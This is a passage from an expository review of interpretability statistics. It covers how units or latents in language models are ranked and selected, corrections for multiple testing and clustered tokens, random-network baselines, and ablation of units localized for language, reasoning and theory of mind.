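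For the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had another language model write counterexamples. One latent was active on text explaining how to approach a question step by step. It was also active on a passage about hikers who "first need to navigate the steep ridge", and inactive on a rewording of a reasoning text that had activated it. All 248 latents tested this way in the main experiments failed.

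To meet that strict standard, a latent had to stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases in other contexts and stay active when real reasoning was reworded. The test rules out a single latent that tracks reasoning in general, but the model could still spread reasoning over many latents, and a latent that responds to "wait" could contribute to it.

### Methods that compute different values

Older studies of neurons mostly compared a difference in averages with classifiers. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT by their relevance to properties such as tense and gender. They used three methods:

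- The absolute difference in averages between words with different values of the property, such as past and present tense.
- The size of each neuron's weight in a linear classifier trained to predict the property.
- A greedy search, which starts with the neuron that best predicts the property alone, then adds whichever neuron most improves the prediction.

The weight a classifier gives a neuron depends on the other neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, a difference in averages ranks both high, but a greedy search is unlikely to add the second after choosing the first. These methods can therefore disagree even when each works as intended.

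Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from each of three methods in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. Random lists would share 13 neurons between any two methods and 1.7 among all three, and the actual three-way overlap was higher than that in every combination. The linear classifier and the difference in averages usually shared the most neurons. A ranking could also carry over to new data. For example, when neurons were ranked by difference in averages, the Spanish and French top-100 lists for grammatical number shared 70 neurons.

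The threshold of 1.7 out of 100 is low, since three methods could exceed it while agreeing on only two or three neurons. The best method also depended on the purpose, since the difference in averages was usually the weakest of the three for predicting the property but the most effective for editing it.

Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to six methods, three models and lists of 10 to 50 neurons. Only the pairs of methods that agreed most shared over 60% of their top neurons, though the paper's summary gives this figure for the methods in general. The difference in averages overlapped 66% with an elastic net, a classifier whose training pushes most weights toward zero. The elastic net overlapped up to 64% with the lasso, nearly the same classifier trained slightly differently.

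Most pairs agreed much less. The table shows each method's average Jaccard index with the others in BERT:

| Method | Average Jaccard with other methods |
|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.27 |
| Elastic net | 0.26 |
| Lasso | 0.24 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 |
| Threshold overlap | 0.16 |
| Greedy search | 0.09 |
| Random list | 0.02 |

The random score matches the formula, which gives an average chance level of 0.02 for lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons out of 768. Fan and colleagues define their pairwise figure as the intersection of two lists, but their published percentages are probably Jaccard indices. They report less than 3% for random lists, for which the expected Jaccard index is 2% and the expected shared fraction is 3.9%. If the percentages are Jaccard indices, the best pair, reported at 66%, shared about 80% of its neurons.

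There are no known correct answers for these neurons, so Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign of quality, as if each method were voting for its top neurons. They acknowledge that similar methods can outvote a better one. The elastic net and the lasso, for example, raise each other's scores. Methods that share a flawed dataset can also agree for the wrong reason, as the reasoning latents show.

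### Overlap in a modern language model

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared selection methods in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their components are rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one coordinate of a layer's output. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1.38 million of them. The methods score each row by its value on ordinary text and don't contrast two conditions. They include:

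- Mean activation, the average size of the row's output.
- Wanda, which multiplies the size of the row's weights by the size of its inputs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the network layer by layer.
- Integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient at 16 steps between zero and the actual input.
- A consensus that averages each row's rank by LRP and by IG.

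The overlaps below are for the 30% of rows that each method marks for removal, where chance is 0.18.

| Methods compared | Spearman, all rows | Jaccard, attention | Jaccard, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda and mean activation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| LRP and IG | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| LRP and mean activation | −0.36 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| LRP and random | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The two attribution methods agreed moderately. LRP and mean activation agreed less than two random lists would. In the attention layers, they marked almost entirely different rows, so the rows with the smallest outputs were rarely those with the least effect by LRP's estimate. Changing the contrast statistic could not remove this kind of disagreement, because the methods start from different measurements.

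Low overlap doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In a separate experiment, Eswar and colleagues used LRP and IG to find rows that make a model comply with harmful requests, contrasting harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. The top 1% of rows by each method had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, which means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows picked by one method were also picked by the other, although the paper says 3 to 6. Yet in LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing either method's rows raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%.

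The choice of rows still mattered. In a repeat measurement, zeroing the rows LRP picked for hateful requests produced 81% refusals, while zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer produced an average of 27%. Many different sets of rows can apparently produce the same change, so a researcher who finds one can say that editing it changes refusal, but not that it is the set responsible.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

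Researchers often check a ranking by recomputing it on different data. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings based on 8 and 128 text samples, then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6.

| Method | Spearman, 8 and 128 samples | Jaccard, lowest 30% | Perplexity after removal |
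|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |
| Random | – | – | 762,286 |

Ranking rows by mean activation gave almost the same order with 8 samples as with 128, because a row's average output size is easy to estimate from a little text. But removing the lowest-ranked rows broke the model. A row with a small output can still be essential to later layers.

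LRP was the least stable method and did worse than IG and the consensus, so instability isn't a sign of quality either. Five methods are too few to establish a general relationship between stability and accuracy, but the table does show that a stable ranking can fail badly.

The two overlap measures differ for IG. Its Spearman correlation was close to perfect, at 0.965, but when the researchers selected 10% of rows instead of 30%, the Jaccard index between the two samples was 0.57, so more than a quarter of the selected rows changed.

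Which method does better also depends on how many rows researchers remove. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10% of rows by mean activation left perplexity at its original 19.0, while zeroing the lowest 10% by IG raised it to 57. At 20%, selecting rows by mean activation made the model unusable, while selecting them by IG raised perplexity only to 71.

Agreement between LRP and IG helped identify rows that could be removed with little harm. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues zeroed only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30%, and perplexity barely rose, from 10.6 to 10.7. The increase was small partly because the two lists share about two thirds of their rows, so the test removed about 20% of all rows instead of 30%. But removing 20% by the consensus ranking raised perplexity to 30, so removing fewer rows doesn't fully explain the result. LRP and IG calculate importance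 differently and their errors may differ, which makes their agreement more informative than agreement between d and AUROC on the same activations.

Average scores can also hide unstable rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues studied a common way of grading latents, in which one language model describes what a latent responds to and another tests the description. They repeated the process with different random samples from the same text collection. For three of the four grading methods, the ten best-graded latents from one sample overlapped with those from another about as much as two random lists would. Yet the average grade hardly changed across most of the conditions they tested.

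These grades measure descriptions rather than differences between conditions, but the same check works for a contrast statistic. Researchers can split their inputs at random, rank the components on each half with the same statistic and calculate the Jaccard index of the two top-k lists. If the index is only 0.4 when both halves are ranked by d, then an index of 0.4 when one half is ranked by d and the other by AUROC is no evidence that the two formulas pick different components.

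## What changes when very many units are tested at once?

Ranking units by a contrast statistic always puts some at the top, even if none of them has anything to do with the behavior. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, and each layer's output has 4,096 coordinates, which makes 131,072 units. If none of these units truly differed between target and control inputs, about 5% would still have a p-value below 0.05, and a researcher who used that threshold would report about 6,554 units as significant. A researcher who kept the top 1% would report 1,310 units regardless of the data.

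The highest-scoring of these noise units would look convincing. If the units are independent and there are 240 inputs per condition, the largest |t| among 131,072 noise values is typically about 4.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 5 in a million and a Cohen's d of 0.42. With only 10 inputs per condition, the highest-scoring noise unit would have a d of about 2.9, higher than unit B's.

Papers use both fixed percentages and significance thresholds to select units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and keeps the top 1% of units by Welch's t. It repeats the main analyses with 0.5% and 5%, which shows whether the results depend on how many units are selected, but any fixed percentage would select units even if all the differences were noise. *TopoLM* (2024) keeps every unit that passes a significance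 test corrected for the number of units, so it can select none.

Top-k selection does no harm if many more than k units respond to the behavior. But if k is 1,310 and only 300 units respond, the list will include 1,010 units that don't, even if all 300 rank at the top.

### Three ways to set a stricter cutoff

The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For the Llama model this gives 0.05/131,072 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which requires a |t| of about 5.1 when there are a few hundred inputs or more. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, however the units are correlated. For a million units, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the required |t| is about 5.45, only 7% higher for nearly eight times as many units.

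Avoiding even one false positive may be too strict a goal for a researcher who plans to test the candidates again by intervention. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives in the list. For V units and a tolerated share q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last position i at which the p-value is no larger than i × q/V.
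3. Keep the units in positions 1 to i.

If no unit responded to the behavior, about V × p of them would fall below any cutoff p. If i units actually fall below it, then about V × p/i of the list could be false, and the rule keeps this share at or below q. With 131,072 units and q at 5%, the cutoff depends on how many units pass:

| Units that pass | Cutoff for p | Required t, ignoring sign | Expected false positives, at most |
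|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.12 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.55 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.89 | 500 |

A unit with a t-statistic of 4 would be left off a list of 100 units but included in a list of 1,000, so whether it counts as a discovery depends on the other units' results.

The third method, the maximum-statistic permutation test, builds its cutoff from the data. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a software package for such tests, describes the procedure:

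1. Shuffle the condition labels among the inputs, using the same shuffle for every unit.
2. Recalculate every unit's statistic and record only the largest, ignoring sign.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Keep the units whose real statistic is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Each shuffle applies to all units at once, so it preserves the correlations between them. The test therefore needs no assumption about those correlations (*Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking*, 2017). If the units are independent, the test is equivalent to the Šidák correction (*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, 2019), whose threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/V), or 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ here, almost the same as Bonferroni's.

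If the units are correlated, the permutation test can be much less strict than Bonferroni. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a coordinate's value in one layer carries over into the next. In the extreme case, where every coordinate had the same value in all 32 layers, there would be only 4,096 different tests. The permutation test would then require a |t| of about 4.4, while Bonferroni would still require 5.1.

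A permutation test based on the maximum statistic across units is also practical, because it needs only a few thousand shuffles and researchers can reuse the stored activations for all of them. A separate permutation test for each unit would need at least 2.6 million shuffles before any p-value could fall below the Bonferroni threshold.

### The cutoff moves but the order stays

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both keep the units with the smallest p-values and differ only in the cutoff. Neither changes the order of the units, which depends on the statistic, so neither can settle whether A or B should rank first. They also have no effect on a top-100 list if more than 100 units pass.

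The maximum-statistic test also preserves the order, but its cutoff depends on the choice of statistic. Suppose one coordinate has an SD of 1,000 in both conditions, with 100 inputs per condition. If the labels were shuffled repeatedly, 5% of shuffles would give that coordinate a signed difference beyond ±277. A test using the signed difference would therefore have a cutoff of about 277 for every unit, and both A, with a difference of 2, and B, with 0.2, would fail. If the test used t instead, the cutoff would be about 5, and B would pass with its t of 14.1. The maximum-statistic test therefore suits statistics that put all units on a common scale.

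Correcting across the whole model can also leave errors concentrated in one subset of the results. In *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 tests in which a quarter had a real negative effect and none had a positive one. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg to two-sided p-values. On average, 4% of discoveries were false, but 99.9% of the runs produced at least one positive discovery, and every positive discovery was false.

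A researcher who wants only units that are more active on target inputs would make this mistake by correcting two-sided p-values and then discarding the negative results. Correcting each sign separately lowered the error rate on the positive side to 5.5%, but it also raises the chance of at least one false result to about 9% when no test has a real effect.

Claims about individual layers have the same problem, because an FDR of 5% across 32 layers doesn't limit the rate in any one layer to 5%. If layer 20 has no responsive units, for example, all of its discoveries are false. Winkler and colleagues explain that Bonferroni avoids this problem because its 5% limit on the chance of any false positive in the whole model also applies to each part.

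Any hard cutoff also hides near misses. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a brain imaging example in which only one region, on the right side, passed the corrected threshold. Displaying the weaker results too, with the weakest most faded, revealed a similar response on the left. In a language model, a layer with 50 units at a t of 5.0 would have no labeled units under Bonferroni, while a layer with one unit at 5.2 would have one. Publishing every unit's score would let readers see how small this difference is.

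### Rare units and small samples

A stricter threshold is hardest to pass for units that rarely fire, because their t-statistic depends on how many times they fire. With 240 inputs per condition and a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 units, a unit that never fires on controls and has the same activation whenever it fires must fire on about 24 target inputs (10%) to pass.

The exact number of firings needed depends on the test. With 24 firings, t is 5.15, which just passes Student's test. Welch's test has fewer degrees of freedom here, so it requires 25. An exact permutation test, which calculates how often a random relabeling would put all the firings in one condition, requires 22.

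Collecting more inputs solves the problem, but a unit that rarely fires may need a great many. Unit D fires on 5% of target inputs and would need about 500 inputs per condition to pass, while a unit that fires on 0.1% would need about 26,000. A researcher with a smaller dataset can't conclude that such units play no part in the behavior because they fail the test.

With very few inputs, such as Jamaa and colleagues' 10 stories per condition, a unit can fail a Bonferroni-corrected permutation test even if every target value exceeds every control value. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 inputs into two groups of 10. For such a unit, only the real division and the one with the groups swapped give so large a difference, so the two-sided p-value is 2/184,756, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 28 times the Bonferroni threshold.

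Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a perfect unit passes only if at least 29 units, including itself, do about as well. Noise alone would produce an average of 1.4 perfect units among 131,072, so 29 is the smallest number that keeps the expected share of false positives below 5%. With 13 inputs per condition instead of 10, a perfect unit could pass the Bonferroni correction on its own.

Two tests can get around this limit, but both rely on the size of the gap between the conditions. With 10 inputs per condition, a unit can pass a Bonferroni-corrected t-test if its t exceeds about 7.8, which corresponds to a d of 3.5. This test assumes a normal distribution even far out in the tails, and 20 values provide almost no evidence about the tails. The maximum-statistic test compares a unit's t with the largest t that shuffling produces anywhere in the model. Unit E, with a d of 6, would have a t of 13.4 and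 would probably pass, since shuffled noise would rarely exceed 8.

### Large samples and small effects

Researchers who treat each token as a separate input have the opposite problem. With 100,000 independent tokens per condition, t is 224 times d, so a unit passes the Bonferroni threshold with a d of only 0.023. If its values are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.506. Such a unit does differ between conditions, but its value is almost useless for telling which condition a token came from.

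A significance test therefore needs a minimum effect size alongside it, like the one Ma and colleagues used. A stricter alternative is to test whether d exceeds a chosen minimum rather than zero. To pass this test with a minimum of 0.2 and a Bonferroni correction, a unit needs an observed d of at least about 0.68 with 240 inputs per condition, or about 0.22 with 100,000. Any minimum on d also excludes units that fire rarely, so researchers looking for those units would need a minimum on another measure, such as the ratio of firing rates.

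Effects of very different sizes can have similar t-values. In one comparison in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), 622 units selected for language had a selectivity of 1.39 (measured by d′, which, like d, expresses a difference in SDs) and a t-value of 28.1. In another, 598 units selected for reasoning about other minds had a selectivity of only 0.15 but a t-value of 25.4.

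Those t-values use the units as the sample. They show that most of the selected units have a difference in the same direction, which is likely when units are selected for a higher response to the target and then tested on the same stimuli. Units in one network also share inputs and influence each other, so 598 units don't provide 598 independent pieces of evidence. To learn whether an effect would appear with new stimuli, a researcher needs to use the stimuli as the sample.

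### Tokens from the same text are not independent

The calculation for 100,000 tokens assumed that each token provided new information. Tokens from one text share a topic, an author and a style, and each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Survey researchers adjust for this kind of clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective sample size = n / design effect

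When tokens from the same text are correlated, n tokens in a condition are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of tokens per text and r is the correlation between a unit's values on two tokens from the same text. The divisor is called the design effect. Suppose the 100,000 tokens come from 500 texts of 200 tokens each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the tokens are equivalent to about 4,800 independent ones. This raises the smallest d that should pass the Bonferroni threshold from 0.023 to about 0.10.

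Ignoring the design effect multiplies every t by the square root of that effect, which is 4.6 in this example. A reported t of 5.1 should therefore be 1.1, a value that noise exceeds 27% of the time. If all 131,072 units had the same r and none responded to the behavior, about 35,000 would still pass the Bonferroni-corrected test. That is over five times as many as would pass an uncorrected test at 0.05 on independent data.

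Adding more texts increases the effective sample size in proportion, but using longer texts hardly helps. With 500 texts and an r of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 5,000, however many tokens each text has.

The simplest remedy is to average each unit's values over a text and count the text as one input. In a permutation test, researchers can shuffle the labels of whole texts instead of individual tokens. The same applies to several answers to one prompt or several prompts made from one template.

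Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this principle to an experiment on how Mistral-7B simulates survey respondents. For each type of demographic group, the experiment moved activations between 12 pairs of personas and measured the effect on 20 questions per pair, for 240 measurements. Measurements from one pair share the same personas, so the significance test used a sample size of 12 rather than 240. It flipped the signs of all of a pair's effects together and covered all 4,096 combinations of flips, which makes the smallest possible two-sided p-value about 0.0005. That is small enough for this experiment, which compared only 32 layers and used the maximum-statistic method, but it would be far too large for testing 131,072 units separately.

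### Correlated units

Correlation between units, unlike correlation between inputs, doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them occur together. With 131,072 independent noise units, the number with a p-value below 0.05 would usually fall within about 160 of the expected 6,554. If each coordinate had identical values in all 32 layers, it would usually fall within about 900. A researcher could then find several thousand significant units in a pattern that recurs across layers and mistake the recurrence for confirmation, even though every layer repeats the same chance result.

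Winkler and colleagues note that Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid for correlated units as long as a small p-value for one unit doesn't make small p-values for the others less likely. Coordinates in a network can be correlated in either direction, so this condition may not hold. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is valid for any kind of dependence. It divides the cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V, which is 12.4 for 131,072 units. In the example with 10 inputs per condition, 351 perfect units would have to pass together, instead of 29.

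Correlation also matters for what a discovery means. If one latent responds to praise in movie reviews, every latent that tends to fire alongside it will pass a t-test too. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to ask whether a latent carries information that the others don't. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but no information of its own about the label. The method works as follows:

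1. Create a knockoff for every latent.
2. Train one classifier on the originals and knockoffs together to predict the label.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its original's weight to get a score W.
4. Choose the smallest cutoff τ for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) is at most q, and keep the latents with W ≥ τ.

A latent with no information of its own is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score at least τ below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many such latents score at least τ above theirs.

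Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to 4,096 movie-review sentences and an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. With the target false discovery rate (q) set at 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. Unlike Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg, knockoffs can change the ranking of latents, because a latent with a large t-statistic may have a small knockoff statistic (W) if another latent carries the same information.

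The 512 candidates were the latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. The method needs more inputs than latents, so some latents had to be removed, but this selection removed 98% of them before any test, probably including nearly all the rare ones. The knockoffs also assume that the latents jointly follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes values that are mostly zero, so the true error rate could differ from 10%.

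The result also does not establish the paper's suggestion that the other 383 latents are noise. Two latents that carry the same information may split the weight, and both may fail the test.

### Selected scores shrink on new data

Even when a unit passes a valid test, its score is probably too high. The top-ranked units tend to be those whose scores were raised by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse. In pure noise, the top 1% of units by t have an average d of 0.24 with 240 inputs per condition and 1.35 with 10. On fresh inputs, their average d would be zero in both cases.

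In another part of the Mistral-7B study, Robbani measured this effect while testing whether any of the model's 1,024 attention heads represents demographic groups in a way that matches their real opinions. For each head, Robbani calculated the Spearman correlation, across pairs of groups, between the distance in their survey answers and the distance in the head's representations of them. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates this correlation in the same way that it inflates a contrast between two conditions.

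When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real labels, the best head exceeded that threshold for all six types. Robbani then chose the best head using part of the data and scored it on held-out data, which was either one of four prompt wordings or half the groups.

| Type of group | Best head, same data | Chosen head, held-out data |
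|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The weakest correlation shrank the most. For race and religion, the maximum-statistic test gave a p-value of 0.016, which is reasonable evidence that some head did better than chance. But different halves of the data often gave different top heads. Even for religion and party, the top head overall ranked first in only 87 of 200 random splits. A significant maximum is therefore much stronger evidence that a good head exists than it is of which head that is.

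Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, similarly looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Their localizers compared 100 stories that require such reasoning with 100 that don't. They kept units that were significant after correction, up to 1% of the model. This combines the strengths of the two usual rules, since the list can be short or empty but never unmanageably long.

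They then divided the stories into ten parts. For each part, they selected units using the other nine and tested whether the activity of those units differed between conditions on the part they had left out. If the selected units were noise, about one test in 20 would be significant. The results across 20 models were much better than that:

| Localizer | Significant held-out tests, out of 10 |
|---|---|
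| All stories combined | 9 or more |
| Moral intent | 9 or more |
| Beliefs in economic games | 9 or more |
| False beliefs and desires | 8 or more |
| Communicative intent | 8 or more |
| Stricter "conjunctive" versions | 5 to 7 |

A coding error left out the result for one of the three conjunctive localizers. These localizers compare every set of target stories with every set of controls and score each unit by its lowest t, called the minimum statistic. A unit scores high only if it is more active on every kind of target than on every kind of control, so one unusual set of stories can't produce a high score.

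The simple and conjunctive versions of the score selected partly different units, with an overlap of 50% for false beliefs and 66% for communicative intent. The ranking rule may also be flawed, because it uses the absolute value of the lowest t. On a literal reading, a unit with a t of −8 in one comparison and +8 in all the others would score as high as a unit with +8 in every comparison.

The held-out results are good evidence that the selected units, as a group, respond differently to new stories of the same kind. They don't show that each unit does, because a group can pass even if many of its units are noise. They also wouldn't reveal a flaw that all the stories share, such as the telltale phrases that activated many of Ma and colleagues' reasoning latents. GPT-5 wrote both the selection and held-out stories from the same examples, so units that merely detect words such as "thinks" could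 pass on both.

### When the effect is real but training did not create it

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of comparisons solves only the easiest part of it.

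The paper replaces all of BERT's weights with random ones. For 300 movie reviews, it then measures the correlation between the sentiment of the review and many summaries of the network's activations. Some of these correlations have a p-value below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. The revised version says they should no longer be significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

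In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. Words such as "wonderful" and "boring" enter the network as different vectors, and random layers scramble those vectors without erasing the difference. The activations of a random network can therefore separate positive from negative reviews. This separation is real, so it will survive any correction for multiple testing, but it does not show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

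To detect this, the paper's Appendix A replaces the usual baseline of chance with a set of random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and scores each result. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A researcher who tested 12 layers and applied a Bonferroni correction would need a p-value below 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

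The paper tries this with 100 random networks on three tasks, each time training a simple linear model, or probe, to read some property from the activations:

- For the sentiment of movie reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
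- For the location of places, the probe used a small model called Pythia-160M, and the random versions kept its trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved it. The final layers were clearly better than random.

The label-shuffling test checks whether a unit responds differently between conditions, and the random-network test checks whether training made that difference larger than the architecture and inputs alone would produce. A unit can fail the random-network test and still matter, because a trained model may use information that was already present in the word vectors.

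To apply the test to a ranking of units, researchers could compare the trained and random networks on a summary of the whole ranking, such as the largest |t| or the number of units above a cutoff. Comparing individual units would be meaningless, because unit 700 in layer 12 of a random network has no special relationship to unit 700 in layer 12 of the trained one.

Earlier work suggests that many localizers need this comparison. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) searched for language units by comparing sentences with lists of non-words. They kept the 4,096 units with the highest t-values, out of 524,288 in Llama-2-7B, and did the same in networks with random weights. This top-k selection guaranteed that every network had a "language system" of 4,096 units.

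The units selected from random networks also predicted brain activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the selected units to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to language, and averaged the correlation between predicted and actual activity over five datasets. For GPT2-XL, the average was 0.21 with trained weights and 0.15 with random ones. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.18 with trained weights and 0.24 with random ones. The researchers attribute much of this to the way the architecture splits text into tokens and mixes them together. Showing that units prefer sentences and predict brain activity therefore doesn't establish that training produced them.

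SAE latents have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random networks. In many settings, the latents' automated interpretability scores were similar to those of latents from trained networks. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers another problem more fundamental: several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. In its example, two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the behavior perfectly. More data, a stricter threshold or a comparison with a random network would not favor one circuit over the other. Switching on the units one at a time while the input is off does help,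 because the output turns on each time, which shows that both units affect it.

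## Does removing the units with the highest t-values impair the behavior?

Several groups have ranked every unit in a model by Welch's t, ablated the top 1% and measured how much worse the model performs. The damage is severe for language, but for mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs it is often no greater than the damage from ablating random units.

### The functional localizer

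The method comes from brain imaging. The areas that process language sit in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them in each person with a short experiment called a functional localizer. The person reads sentences such as "The dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of made-up words such as "lut ree umly lond". The researchers identify the small volumes of brain tissue that respond more to the sentences, and study those in the main experiment. Both conditions involve reading, so the difference between them should mostly reflect language.

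The evidence that language depends on these areas comes from patients with damage confined to them. Their language is impaired, but they can still largely do arithmetic and reason about other minds. Researchers can deliberately cause similar damage in a language model.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the method to 18 models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, cutting each to at most 12 tokens.
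2. Record the size of every residual-stream coordinate after each layer, at the last token.
3. Compare the sizes in the two conditions with Welch's t.
4. Keep the units with the highest positive t-values, up to 1% of the total.

Cutting the inputs to 12 tokens may have introduced a second difference between the conditions. Tokenizers usually break a non-word into more pieces than a real word, so the last token of a non-word string is probably often a fragment from the middle of a word, whereas the last token of a sentence is at or near the end of the sentence. Some of the top units may respond to this difference.

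On new materials, though, the units responded most to sentences and least to non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical sentences full of made-up words in between. The brain's language areas show a similar pattern. The units also responded more to sentences than to equations, computer code or random characters.

### Ablating the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated these units in 10 models and tested the models on three language benchmarks: SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, three times per model. The table gives the average score across the benchmarks for two of the models.

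| Model | No ablation | Top 0.125% | Top 1% | Random 0.125% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 68.8 |

Ablation impaired Gemma-2B far more. Ablating the top 0.125% of units, about 46 of them, lowered its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%. In BLiMP, a model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%.

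Across all 10 models, ablating the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on scores (a Cohen's d of 0.8), while ablating random units had a small one (0.1). The p-values appear in the paper as 5⁻⁴³ and 2⁻⁴, probably misprints for 5 × 10⁻⁴³ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. If so, even the random ablations did detectable harm.

The effect was also obvious in the text the models wrote. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after losing its top 1% of language units. After losing a random 1%, it finished the sentence correctly.

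These results show that the models need the top units, but not that they need them only for language. A model that can no longer produce a sentence will fail any task given in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it prevents them from separating language from other abilities the way neuroscientists have in patients.

Within GLUE, scores dropped much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks rely on other units. Alternatively, the models may already have been close to guessing on those tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT2-Large, for example, averaged only 45% on GLUE before any ablation.

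### Weaker results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other localizers from neuroscience, again on 10 models. To find a counterpart to the brain's "multiple demand" network, which is more active during harder mental tasks, they compared 100 hard arithmetic problems (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). To find units involved in theory of mind, they compared 10 stories in which someone holds a false belief with 10 in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. For both localizers, they averaged each unit's activation over all tokens instead of using the last one.

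The test of the arithmetic units used 4,914 multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark, which covers subjects such as algebra, geometry and probability. If the units supported demanding thought, ablating them should have hurt performance most on the hardest questions. Only three of the 10 models clearly showed this pattern. The theory-of-mind test used 620 short stories from the ToMi benchmark, in which someone moves an object and the model must say where a character will look for it or where it is. Ablating the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in four of the 10 models.

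The paper reports statistically significant effects in those groups of three and four models. But it seems to have grouped the models by whether they showed the effect and then tested each group. A group chosen this way would tend to look significant even if the ablations had no real effect. The finding that most models did not show the expected pattern is more reliable.

### The "bottom" units are not a neutral control

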